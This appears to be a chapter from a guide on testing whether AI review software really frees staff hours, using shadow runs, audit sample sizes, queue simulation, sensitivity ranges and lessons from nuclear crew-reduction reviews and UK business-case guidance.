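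The pace of change is probably the biggest difference. FSIS wanted two years of data from every plant before it judged the new system, which was reasonable because chickens changed little between 2014 and 2019. A company that uses AI for review may replace the model several times in two years, and Meta was already switching models during its moderation rollout. An evaluation on FSIS's schedule would describe software that was no longer in use by the time the evaluation was finished.

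## Testing a staffing offset before relying on it

An organisation that replaces its review software every few months can't spend two years evaluating each version, but it can test a promised staffing offset before anyone leaves the old queue. The order of the test matters because the later steps use numbers from the earlier ones:

1. Time the current work, including appeals, meetings and training.
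2. Make a shadow run and count the escalations and disagreements.
3. Time the escalated cases separately.
4. Audit a random sample of the cases the software would clear.
5. Simulate the queue at its busiest.
6. Turn the single forecast into a range.
7. Name the task that will receive the freed hours, the manager responsible and the start date.
8. Keep the existing posts until the saving has lasted through an agreed period.

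### Timing the current work

The example team from the workload models reviews 10,000 items a week at six minutes each, which takes 1,000 hours. In a real office, some paid hours go to other work. Suppose reviewers spend 800 of the 1,000 hours on items and 200 on appeals, meetings and training. Software that clears 80% of the items could then save at most about 640 hours, not 800, because the remaining reviewers still go to meetings, and appeals may increase.

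The records should cover at least a month, including a busy period, and show the hours for each task. Comparing the total with the roster also helps. If the organisation pays for 1,000 hours and the timed tasks add up to 700, the manager needs to find out where the other 300 go before promising any of them to another team.

Reviewers who know they are being timed may slow down because they fear for their jobs, or hurry to make a good impression. If they take seven minutes per item instead of six, the old workload and the saving both look 167 hours a week larger than they are. Time stamps from before anyone mentioned the software are the best protection. If there are none, the manager can discard the first two weeks of timing, report only team totals, and check whether the team completed as many items as usual. Reviewers' own guesses about the time they would save are no substitute for timing,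 as METR's first trial of developers showed.

### Making a shadow run

During a shadow run, people still review every item, and they shouldn't see what the software decided, because they might simply agree with it.

Suppose the software would clear 8,000 of one week's 10,000 items, and human reviewers reject 240 of those 8,000. An experienced colleague then examines the 240 disagreements without knowing which decisions were the software's. If the colleague agrees with the reviewers in 80 cases, the software made at least 80 errors, or 1% of the items it would have cleared. The reviewers were wrong in the other 160 cases, so counting every disagreement against the software would have tripled its apparent error rate. This comparison misses items that the software and the reviewers both wrongly cleared, so the items they both cleared need a separate audit.

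The remaining 2,000 items are the escalations. During the shadow run, people review them mixed in with easy ones, but after the launch they may see nothing else. A few reviewers should therefore spend a couple of weeks reviewing only escalations, with whatever summary the software will provide. The forecast should use their mean time per item, because a few cases take very long and the median can badly understate the total. If 90 of 100 escalations take eight minutes and ten take an hour, the median is eight minutes but the mean is 13.2. At 2,000 escalations a week, reviewers would need 440 hours, but a forecast based on the median would predict only 267.

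Shadow runs use a lot of staff time, mostly because they delay the savings. People would have reviewed the items anyway, and settling 240 disagreements a week at twelve minutes each adds only 48 hours. But if the software saves 500 hours a week, a four-week shadow run postpones 2,000 hours of savings. That is a lot to postpone for a small change that a manager could reverse the next day. A first test that avoids this delay is to run the software on last year's cases, which gives a rough escalation rate. It can't show how long reviewers will take with the new tool, so escalations still have to be timed on live work.

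The delay is easier to justify when an offset depends on removing experienced people. If the team were then several hundred hours short each week, it would lose more time in two months than the shadow run took, and it might be unable to bring any of those people back.

A shadow run also can't show how people will behave once the software's decisions count. Submitters may learn what the software lets through, and reviewers may come to trust it too much. A new sign-off requirement can't be tested in shadow, because it involves no automated decision. Instead, one team can follow the rule for a month while the organisation measures how long senior staff spend on sign-offs.

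### Auditing the cleared cases

The number of cleared cases an organisation must audit depends on the error rate it can tolerate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that level, it must audit about 3/r cases, where r is the tolerable rate, and find no errors. At six minutes per case, a tolerable rate of 1% requires 300 cases and 30 hours, while 0.1% requires 3,000 cases and 300 hours.

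The rule follows from the probability of a clean run. If 1% of cleared cases contain an error, a random one has a 0.99 chance of being clean, and the chance that 300 in a row are clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 would therefore be quite surprising if the error rate were 1% or higher. Lijo applies the exact version of the formula to the 0.85% threshold in the checking model and finds that 352 clean audits are needed.

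If one of the 300 cases contains an error, the organisation needs a larger sample, about 475 cases with no more than one error for the 1% limit, and it should decide on that option in advance. Starting again with a fresh 300 after each error makes the test too easy to pass by luck. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, each batch has a 5% chance of containing no errors, so someone who tries 14 batches has about an even chance of getting a clean one.

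The calculation also assumes that auditors find every error. If they catch only 70%, a clean run of 300 cases rules out a true error rate above about 1.4%, and the team needs roughly 430 clean cases to rule out 1%. An ordinary sample may contain too few errors to measure how many the auditors catch. Jarmak (2026) gives an example in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* of 1,000 items, 20 of which are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains only two defective items, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. A manager can get a better estimate by mixing forty or fifty cases with known errors into the audit without telling the auditors which they are.

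Different kinds of case need separate audits. If the software handles five languages, 300 clean cases in English don't establish anything about its accuracy in Estonian, and auditing all five to the 1% standard takes 1,500 cases and 150 hours. Jarmak recommends similar caution with AI coding agents, giving them more authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions and not counting good results in one class as evidence for another.

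A low error rate may still be higher than the organisation's previous rate. Lijo therefore recommends blind audits of finished work both with and without the tool, and dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors. If the example team saves 500 hours a week but lets through 50 more errors, the change saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than ten hours, on average, to deal with later. The organisation has to estimate that time itself, because the audit only provides the number of errors.

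### Simulating the busiest weeks

A forecast of weekly hours can show that a team has enough people and still miss long delays, because work arrives unevenly and reviewers can't save idle time for busy days. The team can clear a backlog only in the time its regular work leaves free. If an extra hour of work arrives for a reviewer who is normally busy 80% of the time, clearing it takes five hours. A reviewer who is normally busy 95% of the time has three free minutes an hour, so clearing it takes twenty hours, and more unexpected work will probably arrive before then.

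Standard queueing formulas show how quickly this gets worse. The table gives the average wait before a review starts, assuming that cases arrive at random and take twelve minutes on average, with a good deal of variation:

| Share of time reviewers are busy | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes | 20 minutes |
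| 99% | 19 hours 48 minutes | 1 hour 56 minutes |

Ten people who share a queue cope much better than one person working alone, because somebody is usually about to finish. A team that splits its escalations by language or speciality loses much of this advantage, so it needs more spare time than you would estimate from its total hours.

These formulas leave out Monday mornings, product launches and staff sickness. A simulation can include them by replaying arrival times from the team's busiest weeks and giving each escalation a review time drawn from the measured ones. The manager then removes one reviewer at a time from the simulation until too many cases wait longer than the organisation can accept. The last staffing level before that point is the number of reviewers who have to stay. The rest can move, unless the weekly forecast or a shift minimum requires more people.

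Keeping reviewers busy nearly all the time causes delays that pressure them to read less, even though it may look efficient in a report. Automating the old queue safely therefore requires leaving its reviewers some spare time, and an offset shouldn't count those hours as free.

### From a single forecast to a range

The formula for net hours needs an escalation rate, a time per escalation and a volume, and a business case usually gives a single value for each. The following forecasts all start from 1,000 weekly hours and allow for a 5% audit of cleared items at six minutes each and 60 hours of upkeep and appeals:

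| Forecast | Items escalated | Minutes per escalation | Weekly items | Hours needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 15% | 8 | 10,000 | about 302 | about 698 hours saved |
| Middle | 20% | 12 | 10,000 | 500 | 500 hours saved |
| Unfavourable | 35% | 15 | 20,000 | 1,875 | 875 hours short |

The team could free more than two thirds of its time or need nearly twice as many people as it has. Neither extreme requires an absurd assumption. Doubled volume is well below the tripling of pull requests at the software company, and volume can also jump suddenly. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

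To find out which input matters most, the manager can change one at a time and keep the others at their middle values:

| Input | Values tried | Hours saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly items | 10,000 to 20,000 | 500 to 60 | 440 |
| Share escalated | 15% to 35% | 598 to 208 | 390 |
| Minutes per escalation | 8 to 15 | 633 to 400 | 233 |
| Upkeep and appeals | 30 to 120 hours | 530 to 440 | 90 |
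| Share of cleared items audited | 2% to 10% | 524 to 460 | 64 |

Volume matters most in this example, followed closely by the escalation rate. The audit makes little difference, though managers may be tempted to trim it. A shadow run can estimate the escalation rate to within a few percentage points and the time per escalation to within a few minutes, but it can't predict next year's volume. That estimate has to come from past growth and from asking the people who submit the work about their plans.

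Bad surprises also compound. Added up separately, the effects of doubled volume, a 35% escalation rate and 15-minute escalations would reduce the middle forecast by about 830 hours, leaving the team about 330 hours short. Together they leave it 875 hours short, because each additional item is more likely to need a person and takes that person longer. They may well occur together, for instance when a new AI tool lets people submit many more items of an unfamiliar kind.

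The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has chapters on this kind of sensitivity analysis and on switching values, the input levels at which a decision changes. Suppose the manager wants to promise 200 hours a week, or slightly more than five posts, to another oversight task. With the other inputs at their middle values, the promise fails if volume grows by more than 68%, if the software escalates more than 35% of items, or if the average escalation takes longer than 21 minutes. Those limits are easier to discuss than a range from 698 hours saved to a shortfall of 875, and the organisation can check every month how close it is to them.

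### Naming the receiving task

A testable promise might be that, from 1 March, staff in five named posts will spend a combined total of at least 180 hours a week investigating high-risk launches, under a manager who can delay a launch. The organisation also has to record how many hours people already spend on that task. Otherwise it could relabel existing work and report an increase.

The manager of the receiving task should agree to the date and confirm that the reviewers can do the work. If the five reviewers each need 80 hours of training, the first 400 hours saved go to that, and someone experienced has to teach them.

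Reviewers aren't fully reassigned if they must return whenever their old queue gets busy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for a similar conflict when it examines control room jobs. Its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) gives the example of a senior operator who has to keep an overview of the whole plant and could lose it if the job also included operating the controls. A review team can avoid the conflict by keeping enough people on the old queue for its ordinary peaks and calling others back only in defined emergencies.

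The organisation should then keep all the existing posts for an agreed period, perhaps six months, that includes the busiest season and at least one software update. It can move two of the five reviewers first and the other three later. If the promise is genuine, keeping the posts adds nothing to the planned salary costs, because all five reviewers were going to stay on the payroll anyway. If the finance department objects, it may have been counting on job cuts.

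Posts can also disappear without anyone deciding to cut them. If two reviewers resign during the trial and nobody replaces them, the remaining reviewers will have to spend some of the hours promised elsewhere on the old queue. The agreement therefore has to cover vacancies as well as dismissals.

### How a nuclear regulator tests a smaller crew

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a method for deciding whether automation lets a smaller crew do the same work safely. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. Newer plants rely more on automation, so their owners may ask to run them with fewer people.

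In its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), the NRC expects an applicant to start by estimating the time, the number of people and the knowledge each task requires. For the human actions that matter most to safety, the applicant must add a time margin and justify it. The analysis must cover emergencies, maintenance and testing as well as normal operation, and include the work of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. The applicant then assigns tasks to posts, revises the original staffing goal as better information comes in, and reports a test of the final crew size.

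The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator Staffing Requirements* (NUREG-1791, 2005) covers that test. Applicants can use experience from similar plants, simulator exercises with real crews, computer models of human performance, or a combination. The scenarios have to be hard enough to challenge the crew, and the applicant has to state what counts as a pass. The NRC's examples include taking no more than 10% longer than normal to complete tasks and omitting no actions. Workload must be neither excessive nor so low that operators have hardly anything to do. Finally, the NRC judges whether the smaller crew gives at least as much assurance of public safety as the existing rule.

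Finishing on time isn't enough, because a crew under high workload may do everything correctly and still be "fragile", with little or no margin for another complication (NRC, 2016). A review team that clears its queue only by being busy 99% of the time has the same weakness. For manual actions on which a plant's safety analysis depends, the NRC also wants the time estimates checked by people who didn't make them. If the margin is small, for instance less than 30 minutes, they should check the estimates with at least two methods. A company could copy this by having someone outside the automation project repeat the timing of escalated cases.

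#### From six operators to three

NuScale, which designs small reactors, went through this process for a plant with up to 12 reactors and a single control room. It first proposed a crew of six. Nuclear Engineering International reports that two crews each completed three of the most demanding scenarios on a simulator over two weeks in August 2016, and that the NRC audited one of those weeks. NuScale later repeated the exercise with different scenarios and crews of three. According to the *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, both crews met all the criteria, and the committee agreed that three operators were enough.

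Three scenarios and two crews make six runs. Even if the runs were a random sample, which they weren't, six successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 39% under the audit rule. The committee also relied heavily on the plant's design. Operators can shut down a reactor easily, and none of the accidents the plant is designed for requires them to act within 72 hours. Most review teams have less time than that, so they need more evidence from the test itself.

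The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also wanted an extra, independent engineer alongside the crew during the first start-up, until operators had experience of running several reactors together. It warned that operators could become over-confident in the computer displays and recommended drills in which the displays partly fail in confusing ways. Similarly, a company can keep extra reviewers on the queue at first. It can also occasionally show reviewers a plausible but wrong recommendation to see whether they notice, as long as it stops any resulting decision from taking effect.

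In March 2026 the NRC extended the method to plants licensed under new rules, which let applicants propose their own minimum crew if they can justify it. However, the NRC tests whether the remaining crew can do the job and has no reason to ask what the other operators do instead. A company that promises to reallocate reviewers also needs to prove that the reallocation happens.

### Optimism and double counting in UK business cases

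British officials assess spending proposals under *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's guide to comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different options. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias warns that project appraisers tend to be too optimistic, so they must explicitly adjust their estimates of cost, benefit and duration. They base the adjustments on data from past or similar projects and allow for what is unusual about the new one. If they have no good data of their own, they can use standard percentages.

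HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists these by type of project. It adds between 10% and 200% to the capital cost of equipment and development projects, and up to 41% to the operating cost of outsourcing. The percentages come from a 2002 review of large public procurement by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, and none of the categories fits AI review well. As an illustration, adding 41% to the 500 hours the example team still needs in the middle forecast gives 705, which reduces the saving from 500 hours to 295.

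An organisation's own record is a better guide. If its last three tools saved 60%, 45% and 70% of the staff time forecast in their business cases, it should probably start by counting on around 290 of the 500 hours forecast for a new one. This requires someone to have kept the old forecasts and measured the results.

The Treasury's two kinds of saving, those that release cash and those that don't, also need different proof. To prove a saving that releases cash, an organisation must show that its budget fell and its results did not get worse. Moving reviewers to another oversight task releases no cash, because the organisation still pays them, so it needs a record showing that more work was done on that task.

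The same hour can't count as both a budget cut and time for oversight. If the finance department books eight posts (300 hours) from the 500-hour saving as a budget cut, only 200 hours remain for oversight, even if two documents each list the full 500. The business case should list the posts to be cut and the posts to be moved, with no post on both lists. It should also give the baseline, calculation and assumptions, and state the saving in posts or shifts that a manager can assign.

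### Measures to track after the launch

The NRC doesn't expect plants to repeat the full test periodically, but it does want long-term monitoring that shows whether operators can still perform the actions the safety analysis relies on. A review team can follow the same principle with a few measures it already half records:

| Measure | What to record | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hours by task | Time spent on escalations, audits, upkeep and the receiving task | Routine hours fall but hours on the receiving task don't rise |
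| Backlog | Number of cases waiting and the age of the oldest | The oldest case gets older for several weeks |
| Substantive review | Share of human reviews with evidence of examination | The share falls while volume rises |
| Silent approvals | Number per reviewer and how long each item was open | Reviewers approve more items in less time |
| Escaped errors | Errors from blind audits, appeals, complaints and incidents | The rate rises among cleared or approved items |

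No single measure is enough, because a team can eliminate its backlog by approving everything, and reviewers can write useless comments if they know that managers count them. It is harder to improve all five measures without doing the work, especially if the auditors of escaped errors don't report to the manager whose saving depends on the result.

Weekly audit results also vary by chance. If the software makes errors in 1% of cleared cases and the team audits 400 a week, it will find four on average, but anything from one to eight would be normal. A jump from three errors to six is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but a doubling that lasts two months is strong evidence.

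The organisation should decide before the launch what it will do when a measure crosses its limit. It might slow down submissions, bring back some of the reviewers or accept longer delays. If it hasn't decided, people will probably take hours from the work those reviewers were moved to, because a growing queue produces complaints sooner than an investigation that never started.

### When a new version voids the result

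A new version of the software may escalate different cases and make different errors, so the results of the shadow run and the audit apply only to the tested version. This is a serious objection to the whole procedure if the supplier updates the model every month.

Much of the preparation remains useful, however, including the timing of the old work and the set of cases on which experienced reviewers settled the disagreements. A company can run a new version on those cases in an afternoon and reject it if it does clearly worse. It also needs some fresh cases, because the supplier may have used the old ones to improve the model. Another 300 clean audits take 30 hours, or about seven hours a week if a new version arrives every month, which the example team has time for.

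At a tolerable error rate of 0.1%, the same monthly schedule takes 300 hours a month, or about 69 hours a week. That is more than the team's whole allowance for upkeep and appeals and would use up 14% of the 500-hour saving. An organisation with such a strict limit would do better to insist on a contract that lets it keep a tested version for six months, which reduces the audit time to about 12 hours a week. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the organisation can't know which version it audited, and it should keep enough reviewers to handle the queue again.
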